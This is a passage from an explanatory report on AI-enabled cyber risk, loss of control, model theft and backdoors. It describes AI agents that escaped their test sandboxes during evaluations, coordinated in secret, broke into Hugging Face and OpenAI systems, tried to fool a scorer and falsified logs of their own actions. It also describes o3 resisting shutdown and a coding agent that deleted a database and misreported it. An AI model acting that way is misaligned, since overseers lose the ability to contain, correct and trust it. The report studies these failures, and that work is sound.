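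The June case complicates the finding that Astra was no better at evasion. Attackers don't need a model that is already good at evasion if they can test their software against a copy of the victim's defences and keep changing it until it gets through. This works much better against common security products than against staff who notice something odd.

On 19 August 2026, the National Security Agency (NSA) and four other US agencies warned of an active threat to industrial controllers made by the German company Siemens. This is the clearest link so far between AI-assisted hacking and equipment that could cause physical harm. In *Defending Against an Active Threat to Siemens S7 Series PLCs* (2026), the agencies describe attackers who look for poorly protected controllers exposed to the internet, then use AI to write scripts that exploit known flaws while posing as ordinary monitoring tools.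 The scripts can read and change a controller's memory and settings.

The targets include energy, water and chemical companies. Some of the controllers perform safety functions, as did the ones the Triton attackers reached in Saudi Arabia. The agencies think the attackers are studying their targets and testing tools so that they can cause disruption later. The agencies did not name a culprit or report any damage.

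The agencies say that AI has dramatically reduced the expertise and time needed to write a working attack tool of this kind. But an attacker who wants to hurt people still has to understand the particular plant. The attackers also depend on mistakes that owners can correct, such as leaving a controller on the open internet with its default password.

All these cases fit GAO's description of AI as a magnifier. The attackers stole data, exploited weak passwords or looked for exposed equipment, as hackers did long before AI agents existed. None of the cases shows an attacker using AI to cause a kind of harm that a skilled human team couldn't have caused.

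### Which attackers gain the most?

A new hacking capability usually spreads in stages. At first only its developer and the strongest states have it, then other well-funded groups buy, steal or copy it, and eventually it becomes a cheap product that ordinary criminals can use. At each stage the capability reaches people who are harder to deter.

AI can spread especially fast when a developer publishes a model's weights. Users can then remove the model's safeguards, and the developer can't ban them or withdraw the model. In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best of these open-weight models were 4 to 7 months behind the best closed ones at hacking. In 2025 the gap had mostly been 6 to 10 months.

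At the July rate, an open-weight model would match the April 2026 version of Mythos Preview between August and November 2026. This is only an extrapolation, and AISI warns that open-weight models may not repeat Mythos Preview's sudden jump. The best open-weight model AISI had tested, the Chinese model GLM-5.2, kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 of the 32-step range and then stalled. AISI and its American counterpart later found that a newer open-weight model, Kimi K3, also trailed the leading American closed models.

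The price will deter few attackers. A full-length attempt at the range cost about $85 with Opus 4.6, an estimated $46 with GLM-5.2 and about $1 with DeepSeek V4-Pro, a weaker open-weight model. An attacker with $10,000 could pay for more than 200 attempts with GLM-5.2. Safeguards did little to stop AISI's testers either. DeepSeek's model occasionally refused a task, but they usually only had to ask again.

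**States.** The strongest states already have excellent hackers, so AI mainly lets them attack more targets with the same staff. They also still have to fear retaliation. A weaker state with a grievance and only a few dozen hackers has more to gain, because AI agents could supply the labour it lacks.

**Terrorists.** Some terrorist groups want to kill as many people as possible and have little to lose from retaliation, but so far they have lacked the skill to do so with cyberattacks. AI could increase their abilities more than anyone else's. The February 2026 case suggests that people with little skill can already use AI to attack many poorly protected devices, but not that they could understand a chemical plant, defeat its independent safeguards and keep the staff from responding. A group that wants to kill people soon will probably still find it easier to use a bomb or a vehicle. The danger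 would grow if an AI agent could plan and carry out the whole attack, because the group would then need only the intention and the money.

Most criminals only want money, but there are so many of them that they may still cause more deaths than terrorists do. If AI doubled the number of successful ransomware attacks on American hospitals from the level Neprash and colleagues studied, and nothing else changed, another dozen or so older patients would die each year. That is far from a catastrophe, but of all the ways AI could help attackers, this one has the strongest evidence of deaths. A gang could also lose control of its software, as the makers of NotPetya seem to have done, and cause much greater harm.

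### From uplift to expected harm

Murray and colleagues try to work out how much more harm a government should expect when attackers use AI. They estimate how AI would change every factor in their models. In one of their scenarios, state hackers (OC4) enter the office network of a large power company, move into its operational technology, and cut off the power.

Murray and colleagues start with a baseline in which AI gives attackers no help. They base it on past attacks and ask a specialist to check it. They then link each factor to a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks for AI models. One benchmark, Cybench, contains 40 puzzles from hacking competitions, and another, BountyBench, contains 40 real flaws that companies had paid people to find.

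The estimators then judge, for example, how likely an attacker is to get from the office network to the industrial controls with the help of an AI system that can solve a given benchmark task. They give a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lies between those two values. These answers set the ranges from which Murray and colleagues draw their random samples.

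The numbers below are invented to show how the calculation works. Each successful attack cuts off 1 million people for a week, which costs about $1 billion at the rate in GovAI's scenario.

| Factor | Without AI | With AI | Uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of attackers | 4 | 5 | × 1.25 |
| Attempts per group per year | 0.5 | 0.6 | × 1.2 |
| Chance of entering the office network | 50% | 60% | × 1.2 |
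| Chance of then reaching the industrial controls | 20% | 40% | × 2 |
| Chance of then cutting off the power | 20% | 25% | × 1.25 |
| Damage per success | $1 billion | $1 billion | × 1 |
| **Expected damage per year** | **$40 million** | **$180 million** | **× 4.5** |

Expected damage rises four and a half times because the improvements multiply together, though no single factor more than doubles. Successful attacks go from one every 25 years to one every five or six years. If each successful attack killed 30 to 80 people, as past blackouts suggest, expected deaths would rise from about 1–3 a year to about 5–14.

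The result for the power company depends on guesses that came largely from an AI model. Nine human specialists gave estimates for only one of the nine scenarios, ransomware against small firms. For the other eight, Murray and colleagues asked Claude Sonnet 4.5 to answer as five imaginary experts with different backgrounds, and one human specialist looked for implausible answers.

Human specialists and an AI both made estimates for the ransomware scenario. The AI's probabilities were usually close to the specialists', but its quantities, such as the number of attackers, were often lower, by as much as 70%. Errors multiply, as uplift does. If the AI put the number of groups, the attempts per group and the damage per success at half their true values, it would underestimate expected damage by a factor of eight. For ransomware, the specialists' estimate of the increase in total risk could be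 more than ten times the AI's.

The AI's estimates also imply that the models available in late 2025 would reduce the harm from espionage by the strongest states. Its explanation was that the tools might mislead skilled hackers, but Murray and colleagues think that part of the effect comes from how the AI stated its uncertainty. The benchmarks also don't test some skills, such as social engineering (tricking people into giving up access), so an estimator has to guess how well an AI that solves hacking puzzles would do at them.

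The reasoning behind the estimates may be more useful than the numbers. For the large power company, the imaginary experts consistently said that the AI of 2025 couldn't give meaningful help with sophisticated exploits, but that an AI able to solve the hardest benchmark tasks probably could. Astra has since written working exploits for previously unknown flaws. If the imaginary experts were right that sophisticated exploits are the bottleneck, AI's contribution to this kind of attack has grown since Murray and colleagues ran their models in October 2025.

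In late 2025, Saeri, Graham and colleagues (2026), in *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence*, asked 272 experts to rate AI risks over three rounds, letting them see each other's reasons and revise their ratings. The experts who rated "weapons & cyberattacks" gave it a 21% chance of causing a catastrophe by late 2030 if governments and companies took no new measures, and 12% if they made practical, cost-effective efforts. More of the panel named it as one of their three biggest worries than named any other risk.

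The 21% figure covers autonomous, biological, chemical and nuclear weapons as well as cyberattacks, and Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about cyberattacks separately. An expert who feared only an engineered pandemic could have given the same answer as one who feared only a blackout. Purely financial disasters count too, so the figure isn't the chance of a cyberattack that kills a million people. The study shows that many experts are worried, but not how much of their worry is about deadly cyberattacks.

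### Why many practitioners are sceptical

Professionals who respond to cyberattacks often think that warnings of an AI catastrophe focus on the wrong problem. The Financial Times published their case on 21 November 2026, and the Romanian broadcaster Antena 3 retold it. Two months earlier, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had warned that a swarm of AI agents might be able to take over the whole internet within 6 to 12 months. Robert Lee of Dragos considers such scenarios a distraction from the crime and sabotage that AI already assists. He thinks the situation is worse than most people realise, though not as bad as they like to imagine.

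Sceptics can point out that Charl van der Walt's team at Orange Cyberdefense found no fully automated AI attack among its 2026 extortion cases. Extortion was also growing quickly before AI agents were much use. The team counted 33 active gangs in 2020 and 114 in 2025, and van der Walt attributes the growth to things like cryptocurrency, which makes ransoms easier to collect, and criminals becoming more professional. He thinks AI exposes security problems rather than creating them.

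Marcus Hutchins says that hackers mostly use tools such as ChatGPT for phishing, which means sending messages that trick people into giving up their passwords. He says attackers won't spend time and money on zero-days, which are software flaws the maker doesn't yet know about, if they can get in for free.

Hutchins convincingly explains why criminals haven't used AI's more advanced skills, but this doesn't show that those skills aren't real. By the same reasoning, criminals might start using them if more organisations demanded a second proof of identity, because a stolen password would then be worth less and a gang might find it cheaper to have an AI agent look for flaws.

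Van der Walt's finding is harder to interpret. Full automation is a demanding standard that even the Chinese campaign of 2025 wouldn't meet, because people made some of the decisions. Victims often can't tell whether a person or an AI model wrote the attacker's software. The strongest models were also hard for criminals to obtain during those months. Anthropic had restricted access to Mythos Preview, and the best open-weight model AISI had tested by July couldn't finish the range. The absence of automated extortion up to September 2026 is therefore good evidence about the AI tools most criminals had, but weak evidence about what they will do with better ones.

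The test results have the opposite weakness, because they show what the best models can do under favourable conditions, with the developer's cooperation and no penalty for failure. It seems most reasonable to trust the practitioners about the present and treat the tests as a warning about the next year or two, since the models anyone can download have trailed the best closed models by only months.

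The two sides disagree least about industrial equipment. Security experts told the Financial Times that the biggest shift in favour of attackers so far has been in operational technology. Attacks on these systems used to take highly specialised knowledge and months of expensive planning. Lee says that hackers can now ask AI models to read equipment manuals and study past accidents, and that many plants are poorly protected because they used to be so difficult to attack.

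### Could defenders gain more than attackers?

In the long run, AI may help defenders more than attackers. A software maker knows how its own program works and can search the code for flaws before selling it. Once it fixes a flaw, attackers can no longer use that flaw on computers that install the fix. If AI finds old flaws faster than programmers create new ones, attackers will have fewer to exploit. AI can also watch networks for intruders and respond to attacks automatically. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence* recommends both uses, along with strengthening systems in advance.

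According to Antena 3, American researchers used models from OpenAI and Google in August 2026 to find flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. The flaws had gone unnoticed for more than ten years. An attacker who found any of them first could have used it as a zero-day.

But a flaw stays dangerous until someone confirms it, writes a fix and installs that fix on every affected computer. AI has sped up finding flaws much more than these later steps. In *When AI leaves the lab*, an account of a British government trial, officials describe AI agents that flagged possible flaws far faster than people could check them. According to GAO, defenders also struggle with the cost of AI tools, a shortage of staff who understand them, and the lack of any widely accepted way to measure how well the tools work.

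Installing software fixes in a hurry can itself cause outages. In November 2026, US officials blamed a rush of updates for outages that cut off Microsoft email in 70 countries, stopped all air traffic in the United States and disrupted a classified NSA network. Most attackers could not cause disruption on that scale. The CrowdStrike outage gave hospitals good reason to test updates before installing them, but they stay exposed to attack while they test.

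This hurts slow organisations most. Suppose a software maker publishes a fix, and attackers need 30 days to work out from it how to exploit the flaw. A bank that installs the fix within 5 days is never exposed. A hospital that takes 90 days is exposed for 60 of them. If AI lets attackers write the exploit in a day, the bank is exposed for 4 days and the hospital for 89. The bank can probably use AI to cut its delay to a day and be safe again. The hospital may not be able to do the same if it has two overworked technicians and a scanner it can't update without the manufacturer's approval.

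Utilities face a worse version of the same problem. An industrial controller may run for decades, and engineers can't always restart it without stopping the process it controls. Makers no longer provide fixes for some older equipment, so when someone discovers a new flaw, the owner can only replace the machine or cut it off from other networks. If a small waterworks can't afford to do either, the discovery helps only those who want to attack it.

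Lee thinks defenders could win but won't. His pessimism is reasonable for the next few years, at least for the organisations whose failure would kill people. AI could make banks and technology companies much safer while hospitals and small utilities become easier targets. Average losses across the economy could then fall even as the risk to life rises.

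## Why does losing control of an AI system depend on computer security?

Developers watch, correct and stop their AI systems mostly through software, so anyone who can break that software may be able to take away the developers' control. AI models are clearly getting better at breaking software. Most of the dispute is about whether an AI system would use that skill against the people in charge of it. People can also lose control without any hacking, and outsiders can cause a loss of control by stealing a model or tampering with it.

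The argument from security to control has four premises:

1. Developers watch, correct and stop AI systems through software, including access rights, logs, isolation and custody of the weights.
2. Whoever can break that software can remove the control.
3. AI models are acquiring the skill to break it.
4. Some AI system, or some person tampering with one, will use that skill.

If all four are true, a security failure can lead to loss of control. We can't tell from this argument how often this would happen or how much harm it would do.

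### How much control can people lose?

Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), in *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness*, a playbook from the research organisation Apollo Research, looked for loss-of-control scenarios in 130 publications. They found 40, but only 12 had enough detail for an estimate of the economic damage. They rate each scenario on severity, meaning how many people it harms and how badly, and on persistence, meaning how hard it is to stop. This gives three degrees:

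| Degree | Meaning | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience that people can easily contain | A coding agent deletes a company's database despite instructions to change nothing |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage that people can contain, perhaps at great cost | An AI system locks administrators out of critical infrastructure and resists removal, but people eventually take it offline |
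| Strict loss of control | The worst possible harm, with no recovery | Human extinction |

Stix and colleagues set the line between a deviation, which they don't count as loss of control, and bounded loss of control at about $1.4 billion in damage. A 2011 US government assessment treated a cyberattack on data as a national-level event if it cost at least $1 billion, and they adjusted that figure for inflation. Eight of the 12 scenarios were bounded and four were strict.

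Distinguishing degrees of loss of control is useful, but financial damage is a poor way to measure them. Stix and colleagues use the same damage estimate for both severity and persistence, so their chart can't separate a terrible event that ends in an hour from a milder one that nobody can stop. Like other financial thresholds, theirs could also miss an event that killed hundreds of people. For the risk of mass deaths, whether people can stop the system before the harm spreads matters more than the financial damage.

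### Controls made of software

Suppose a developer has an AI agent fix bugs in the company's programs. The developer depends on software to limit which files the agent can open, record what it does, and keep it off the internet. Software also keeps the model's weights in the developer's custody, so that the model runs only on machines the developer can switch off.

The claim that control runs through software (premise 1) is mostly right. People also have physical controls, such as cutting the power to a data centre, but they first need to know that something is wrong and where the model is running, and they usually learn both from software. Training is a more important exception, because a model that had become reliably cooperative would behave well even if security were weak. Developers can't yet confirm that training has achieved this, so they also need security.

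Premise 2, that breaking the software removes the control, needs more qualification because a developer can have several controls. If an intruder has a 10% chance of getting past each of three independent controls, the chance of getting past all three is 0.1%. But if one administrator's password opens all three and the intruder has a 10% chance of finding it, the chance is 10%. Stolen passwords are a realistic worry. During the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, OpenAI's agents also got into OpenAI's own systems and reached hundreds of stored secrets (passwords and keys that give people or programs access), according to International Business Times' *OpenAI's Models Were Already Breaking Rules* (2026).

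The loss may also be brief. If staff notice the intrusion within an hour, they can change the passwords and restart the machines from a clean copy.

On the other hand, an AI system may not need to break anything. Stix and colleagues distinguish a system's capabilities and propensities, meaning what it can do and what it tends to do, from three things that people decide:

- the deployment context, which is the job the system does and the place where it does it;
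- affordances, which are the tools and resources within its reach, such as an internet connection;
- permissions, which are the actions it is allowed to take with them.

Permissions limit what an AI agent can do. For example, an agent may be able to read a social media site but not post on it. An agent with permission to run any code on a machine can act without its user's knowledge, which leaves the user with little oversight. A mediocre agent with broad permissions can therefore be more dangerous than a highly capable one that is isolated from other systems.

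Stix and colleagues recommend limiting access and permissions because researchers don't agree on which capabilities lead to loss of control, or how much of each it would take. This seems sensible, since a company can change an agent's permissions today without first working out its motives. But they expect the limits to weaken over time. Companies will gain from giving agents more freedom, and a more capable AI system might persuade people to grant it more access.

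### Would an AI system turn its skill on its developer?

There is strong evidence that AI models are learning to break into computers (premise 3). According to unnamed people in Business Standard's *OpenAI models carry out hack in hours that may usually take weeks*, OpenAI's models took hours to carry out the attack on Hugging Face, while a talented hacker would typically need a couple of weeks. But even GPT-6 Astra had no success against fully hardened targets in Irregular's tests, so the risk of losing control of a model depends on its developer's defences as well as the model's skill.

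A developer can use the same skill to repair those defences, by having its model look for flaws in the developer's own code. But the developer would then be relying on the model to inspect the security measures that contain it. A misaligned model could leave a flaw out of its report, so people or a different model would need to check its work.

It is much harder to establish whether any AI system would use the skill against human control (premise 4). In *AI Loss of Control Risk* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly, 2026), the Institute for Security and Technology (IST), an American think tank, proposes seven indicators that humans may be losing control. The last column of this table is a judgement and not part of IST's list.

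| Indicator | What the AI system does | Does it involve breaking security? |
|---|---|---|
| Scheming | Secretly pursues other aims while appearing to cooperate | Not necessarily |
| Manipulation | Exploits vulnerable users or influences its operators | Not necessarily |
| Deception | Creates false beliefs by misstating or leaving out facts | No |
| Self-preserving behaviour | Avoids shutdown, correction or replacement | Sometimes |
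| Unauthorised resource acquisition | Obtains access, data or help beyond what people have allowed | Usually |
| Goal misgeneralisation | Competently pursues the wrong aim in situations that training didn't cover | No |
| Model and behaviour drift | Gradually behaves less well over months of use | No |

Tkeshelashvili and colleagues distinguish these indicators from indications, which are documented cases of the behaviour. They report indications of all seven but say that hard evidence of AI's potential for loss of control doesn't exist. Both can be true, because a model can deceive its user or resist a shutdown without people losing the ability to stop it. Some of the cases are weak. For example, one analysis found security flaws in about 12% of 7,700 files of AI-written code. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues count these flaws as goal misgeneralisation, although human programmers write flawed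 code too.

Palisade Research, an AI safety organisation, tested whether models would let a computer shut down during a task. OpenAI's o3 model interfered with the shutdown in 79 of 100 early trials. Clearer instructions that the shutdown took priority made interference less common but didn't eliminate it in every model.

Training may have taught o3 to get past anything that stops it finishing a task, which would explain why it resisted shutdown even if it had no goal of surviving. The result is the same for the person trying to shut it down, but the two explanations lead to different forecasts. A model whose only goal is to finish a task has no reason to keep resisting once the task is done, whereas a model with a goal of staying on might resist for as long as it could.

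An AI system could also get out of control without having any goal of its own. Stix and colleagues include malfunctions as a possible cause alongside misalignment. The Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence, Cyber, and Global Risk* (2026) gives the example of the Morris worm, a simple program that spread to thousands of computers in 1988, far beyond what its author intended.

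Premise 4 also requires only *some* system to misuse its skill, which is easy to meet. If agents carried out 10 million tasks a day and tried to get around a control in one task per million, there would be ten attempts a day. Staff could probably stop nearly all of these easily. The premise is therefore very likely true of small violations, but unproven for the long, deliberate effort that a bounded loss of control would probably take. The Hugging Face attack is also imperfect evidence about ordinary models because, according to a source in Business Standard, one of the three models involved was misaligned and had not gone through some of the usual training.

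It is much more certain that people will misuse AI systems than that the systems will rebel, since spies and criminals already attack AI companies. But misuse doesn't necessarily involve loss of control in the full sense, which happens only when nobody can direct the model. If a spy agency steals a model and directs it successfully, the developer has lost control of that copy, but the agency controls it.

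### What should count as a warning?

IST also proposes warning levels from 0 to 5. At level 1, the indicators appear only in research. Level 2 covers isolated incidents in real use, and level 3 covers repeated incidents with a consistent pattern. Level 4 involves widespread incidents, strategic concealment and measurable harm. At level 5, the controls have fundamentally failed and harm is spreading. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues do not take a position on the current level, but they warn that by level 4 the systems may already be in use at scale.

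The levels are hard to apply. In 2025, for example, a coding agent erased a live database, created more than 4,000 fake user records and falsely claimed that the deletion was irreversible. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues see deception, self-preserving behaviour and scheming in this case. It matches their description of level 4 in combining three indicators, concealment and measurable harm, but a single incident is not widespread. Stix and colleagues classify the same event as only a deviation.

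IST's levels depend mainly on how worrying the behaviour is, while the degrees used by Stix and colleagues depend mainly on how much damage it does. An incident that does little damage can still be a valuable warning if the same behaviour would be disastrous in a system with more access. However, the database case is not evidence that an AI system is already close to escaping human control.

### Losing control without a break-in

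Breaking into a computer isn't enough to cause loss of control if people can still shut the intruder out. Loss of control can also happen without a break-in. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues describe AI researcher Yoshua Bengio's distinction between active loss of control, in which an AI system undermines human control, and passive loss of control, in which people stop exercising meaningful oversight.

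Suppose a power company lets an AI system plan its repairs, and over ten years the human planners retire without being replaced. The company still has the passwords and the off switch, and its security may be excellent. But if nobody else can plan the repairs, switching the system off could cause blackouts, so the managers might tolerate decisions they don't understand.

Stix and colleagues call loss of control a "creeping problem" because people may be unable to say when it happened. Depending on AI systems also makes hacking more dangerous. Ukrainian engineers ended the blackouts of 2015 and 2016 partly by operating equipment by hand. A company whose staff no longer knew how to do this would take longer to recover from the same attack.

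Stix and colleagues think society will probably reach a "state of vulnerability", in which an AI system has, or could get, enough ability and access to cause loss of control if it malfunctions or is misaligned. They argue that most paths from there eventually lead to loss of control. How long that takes depends on the yearly risk. At a constant 5% a year, the chance of loss of control would reach 50% in about 14 years, but at 0.1% a year it would take almost 700. Stix and colleagues don't estimate the probability, so their argument is a reason to prepare, but we can't tell from it how urgent the danger is.

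### What a thief gets

Stealing a model's weights is the simplest way for outsiders to end the developer's control over it. A thief who copies the weights escapes the safeguards that sit outside the model, such as filters that check its answers, logs of what users ask and the ability to ban an account. The thief can also remove safeguards that are part of the model, such as a trained tendency to refuse dangerous requests, just as users of open-weight models can. The developer could not recall the stolen model, and *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, warns that a thief could redistribute the unrestricted version at scale.

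Theft of a model can be worse than deliberate publication, because a company can choose which model to publish and test it first. A thief might take one the developer never meant outsiders to use. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) adds that thieves don't face the legal, commercial and reputational pressures that encourage companies to deploy their models safely.

A copy of an AI model is of little use without the hardware to run it. *Sovereign by necessity?* (2026), an article on national access to AI, notes that the maker of the open-weight model Kimi K3 recommends at least 64 specialised chips to run it. That would stop most amateurs. A state could easily get that many chips, and a wealthy gang could rent them, though the cloud company might notice what the gang was doing.

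A criminal who stole a leading released model would also soon lose the advantage over criminals who waited for open-weight models to catch up, since those trail the best closed models at hacking by only months. An unreleased model could be worth more to a thief.

Theft of a dangerous AI model raises the risk of losing control mainly by increasing the number of groups that have to handle the model safely. If each group had an independent 2% chance a year of losing control of its copy, the yearly chance that at least one group lost control would be 2% with one group and 18% with ten. Thieves would probably also be worse than the developer at noticing when the model misbehaved, since they didn't build it and may lack the tools to monitor it.

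Protecting the weights doesn't protect everything of value. Rivals can train their own models on another model's answers, a method called distillation. *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* (Townsend, 2026) describes a flaw at OpenAI that let researchers move a model's reasoning into other models, which could have made distillation cheaper. Rivals can also steal the ideas behind a model. RAND considers these harder to protect than weights, because they exist in code, documents, conversations and people's heads, while a company can keep the weights on a few guarded servers.

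### Hidden behaviour

Unlike theft, tampering changes the developer's own model, which everyone uses. An attacker who can alter the weights or the training data might plant a back door, a behaviour that stays hidden until a particular trigger appears. The developer would still have the passwords and the logs, but the attacker would decide what the model did when the trigger appeared.

In Anthropic's 2024 "sleeper agent" study, researchers trained language models to behave normally until a trigger appeared and then write code with security flaws. Ordinary safety training failed to remove this behaviour, and sometimes taught the models to hide it better. The study shows that a developer can't rely on later safety training to undo tampering. It doesn't show that an outsider could plant such a back door in a commercial model, because the researchers planted it themselves and had full access to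 the models.

A developer can detect changes to finished weights by comparing the file with a trusted record each time the model loads. This wouldn't catch a back door that an attacker had planted earlier by corrupting the training data, because the trusted record would already include it. The Federation of American Scientists warns that developers often don't check their training data carefully for such attacks.

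The danger grows with the number of organisations that rely on one model. If 300 water companies used the same AI system to write their control software, a single back door in that system could cause a common-mode failure by putting the same flaw into all of their software. People could lose control through such a security failure even if the AI system had no aims of its own.

Employees and contractors can steal a model's weights or tamper with them more easily than outsiders, because they already have access. They may do it for money, out of conviction or because someone threatens them. If each person with access has a 1 in 2,000 chance of doing so in a given year, the chance that at least one does is about 39% with 1,000 such people and about 2.5% with 50. Companies can therefore reduce the risk a great deal by giving fewer people access, even if they get no better at judging whom to trust.

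### How well do AI companies protect their models?

In 2024, RAND published the study that introduced the OC1 to OC5 scale of attackers. According to Irregular's summary in *Securing AI Model Weights*, the study identified 38 distinct ways to attack model weights and defined five security levels, SL1 to SL5. The levels broadly match the attackers, so SL3 should stop criminal syndicates and insiders (OC3) but not capable states. SL5 could plausibly stop the strongest states' top-priority operations, according to *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026).

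Newer sources disagree about how far AI companies have got in securing their models. The Federation of American Scientists held a meeting of about fifty experts in July 2025 and published its findings in January 2026. The participants worried that many companies still protected their models more like universities or start-ups than like holders of sensitive national technology. They also worried that companies might take a long time to notice a break-in, or learn of it only from someone else. The newsletter article *Closing the AI Security Gap* is more favourable and puts the leading companies at roughly SL3.

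Neither judgement comes from a published inspection of the companies' systems. Both may be fair, because "many" companies includes weaker ones than the leaders, and the leaders may have improved since the meeting. RAND also thinks most leading developers might already follow many of the practices that its lower levels require. None of these sources suggests that the companies could reliably keep out a determined state.

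Outsiders find this hard to check because companies promise different things. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says some have committed to protecting their weights against criminal syndicates and insiders, while others have made no public commitment. Stelling and colleagues quote one company that promised stronger protection "if and when we observe evidence" of dangerous abilities in its models. Waiting saves money on harmless models, but a thief could steal a dangerous one before the company finishes testing it.

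There was no confirmed public case of weight theft as of December 2025, according to the same international report. That is encouraging, but a stolen file is still there after someone copies it, so a company may not realise what has happened. Attackers have succeeded in getting close:

- In 2023 a hacker reportedly entered OpenAI's internal messaging system and obtained details of its technology.
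- In April 2026 an unauthorised group reportedly reached Anthropic's Mythos Preview through a contractor's access, on the day the company began its limited release.
- In October 2026 criminals stole customer data and AI datasets from Fireworks, a company that runs AI systems for other businesses. In a second attack that month they reached its development machines through a cloud provider, as Greig (2026), in *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, reports.

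*Closing the AI Security Gap* describes the first two cases. Using a model without permission is less serious than having a copy of it, because the developer can cut off access. But in two of the three cases the attackers got in through another company, so an AI developer's own defences are only part of the protection its models need.

### Could theft shorten safety work?

Safety work takes time, and a company or country with a comfortable lead has more time to spare. Suppose an American developer is 12 months ahead of its nearest foreign rival and wants to spend 4 months testing a new model. It would still be 8 months ahead afterwards. If the rival stole the developer's best model and was then only 2 months behind, the developer could lose its lead during the same tests. Its managers, or its government, might decide to shorten them.

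The Federation of American Scientists warns that countries can feel pressure to build or deploy AI quickly because others have it. According to *AI Security Priorities*, theft could erase years of advantage. But the developer would change its plans in response only if it knew or suspected that a theft had occurred. An undetected theft could instead do harm by leaving the developer confident of a lead it no longer had. Companies may also hurry because of competitors at home, so perfect security wouldn't end the pressure.

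A shortage of chips limits what a thief can gain from stealing an AI model, but running a finished model takes far fewer chips than training one. Liang Wenfeng, who runs the Chinese company DeepSeek, told investors that he needed 200,000 Huawei chips to train a leading model and that Huawei could give him only 16,000, according to leaked comments in Transformer's *DeepSeek’s boss made the case for export controls*. If 64 of those chips were enough to run a stolen model, 16,000 would run 250 copies.

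Stealing a model is therefore most tempting for a country that lacks chips, because the victim has already done the training. The country would still need a great many chips to develop the next model, so a single theft might let it catch up only temporarily. To keep up, it would have to get more chips or steal again.

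## What did the AI break-ins of 2026 show?

In 2026, AI agents broke into the computers of real organisations that nobody had told them to attack. The best-documented cases all happened while people were testing how well AI models could hack. These cases show that agents will sometimes break rules to finish a task, and that people can take days or months to notice. They contain little sign of AI systems trying to escape human control for its own sake. No published account reports a death or injury.

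Three organisations have described their own incidents. OpenAI published a technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) covers break-ins by its Claude models, and AISI's *Incident Report* covers agents that targeted strangers during one of its tests.

| Date in 2026 | Developer of the models | What the agents reached | Harm done | How and when people found out |
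|---|---|---|---|---|
| 11–13 July | OpenAI | Parts of Hugging Face's production systems | Agents copied private code and data | Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, and OpenAI linked it to its own agents on 20 July |
| 9–19 July | OpenAI | OpenAI's own research systems | Agents gained administrator rights, with no effect on customers' data | A monitoring tool raised an alert on 19 July |
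| Between April and July | Anthropic | Systems of three organisations | Agents stole passwords or keys and reached several hundred rows of one company's data | Anthropic found the cases on 23–24 July by searching old test records |
| 25–28 July | Anthropic and OpenAI, in a test run by AISI | An open-source software project and the people who maintain it | None identified, because the most serious attempts failed | AISI's security team noticed unusual traffic on 28 July |

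### The attack on Hugging Face

OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test with 898 tasks. In each task, an agent has to break into a program through a particular flaw and retrieve a secret code, called a flag, as proof. OpenAI gave the tasks to tens of thousands of agents at once and intended each to work alone, without internet access.

Both restrictions failed. On 8 July agents found a way to leave messages for each other, and some soon reached the internet. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files by 13 July. Wijk and Cotra work for METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works for Redwood Research, an AI safety group. They report that agents handed out assignments, vetoed each other's plans and eventually signed messages to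 prevent impersonation. Roughly 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of these ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol.

The agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's systems on the afternoon of 11 July. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator rights in several parts of its infrastructure. Then, early on 12 July, a large share of the agents, including all the main coordinators, stopped at the same moment. Wijk and colleagues don't know why. So Hugging Face faced a much weaker attack when it locked out the remaining agents on 13 July.

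When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion, it knew that an AI agent was responsible but not whose agent it was, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). OpenAI linked the intrusion to one of its own models four days later, while its staff were investigating agents that had gained administrator rights inside OpenAI.

OpenAI could have acted much earlier. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed some signs and failed to act on others. On 27 June an alert from the monitoring software led staff to agents that were exchanging messages through a shared service, but the staff on call misjudged what the alert meant and advised that the test could continue. On 4 July the agents used the service so heavily that it crashed. Staff then discovered that agents had taken administrative control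 of it, so they took it offline and fixed the flaw. They restarted the tests on 7 July, and the next day the agents found another way through.

### What were the agents after?

Within hours of finding each other, the agents had worked out how to produce the correct flag for any task without breaking into the program. But they had read the research paper on ExploitGym, and they believed that an automated scorer would also check their records and fail them unless they had used the intended flaw. For many tasks, that seemed impossible. They looked for ways to fool the scorer, and attacked Hugging Face largely in the hope of learning how the scorer worked.

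Hundreds of agents attacked a company to learn about a check that OpenAI had never set up. They could have passed by handing in the flags they already had.

OpenAI's report gives a simpler explanation, that the agents were looking for solutions to copy. Wijk and colleagues had an AI model classify the motives of 100 agents that joined the attack on the morning of 11 July, based on the agents' written reasoning. It found that 97 were interested in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts, so most had both motives. The scorer was the main motive for about 60% of them, and solutions or records for about 30%. The researchers didn't have time to check these classifications in detail. Better evidence for their view is that the agents already had the flags, and many were confident that no legitimate solution existed.

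This difference matters to test designers because locking away the answers would stop an agent from stealing them, but an agent that wants to deceive its scorer will look for other ways to do so. In at least 96 of the roughly 1,300 records that Wijk and colleagues examined, an agent had falsified part of the record of its own actions. These were small trials, and the agents meant to fool the scorer rather than people, but people use the same kind of record to find out what an agent has done. OpenAI says no attempt it observed changed the logs that its scorers and monitors ultimately receive. That is hard to reconcile with the falsified records unless the scorers and monitors use a different copy.

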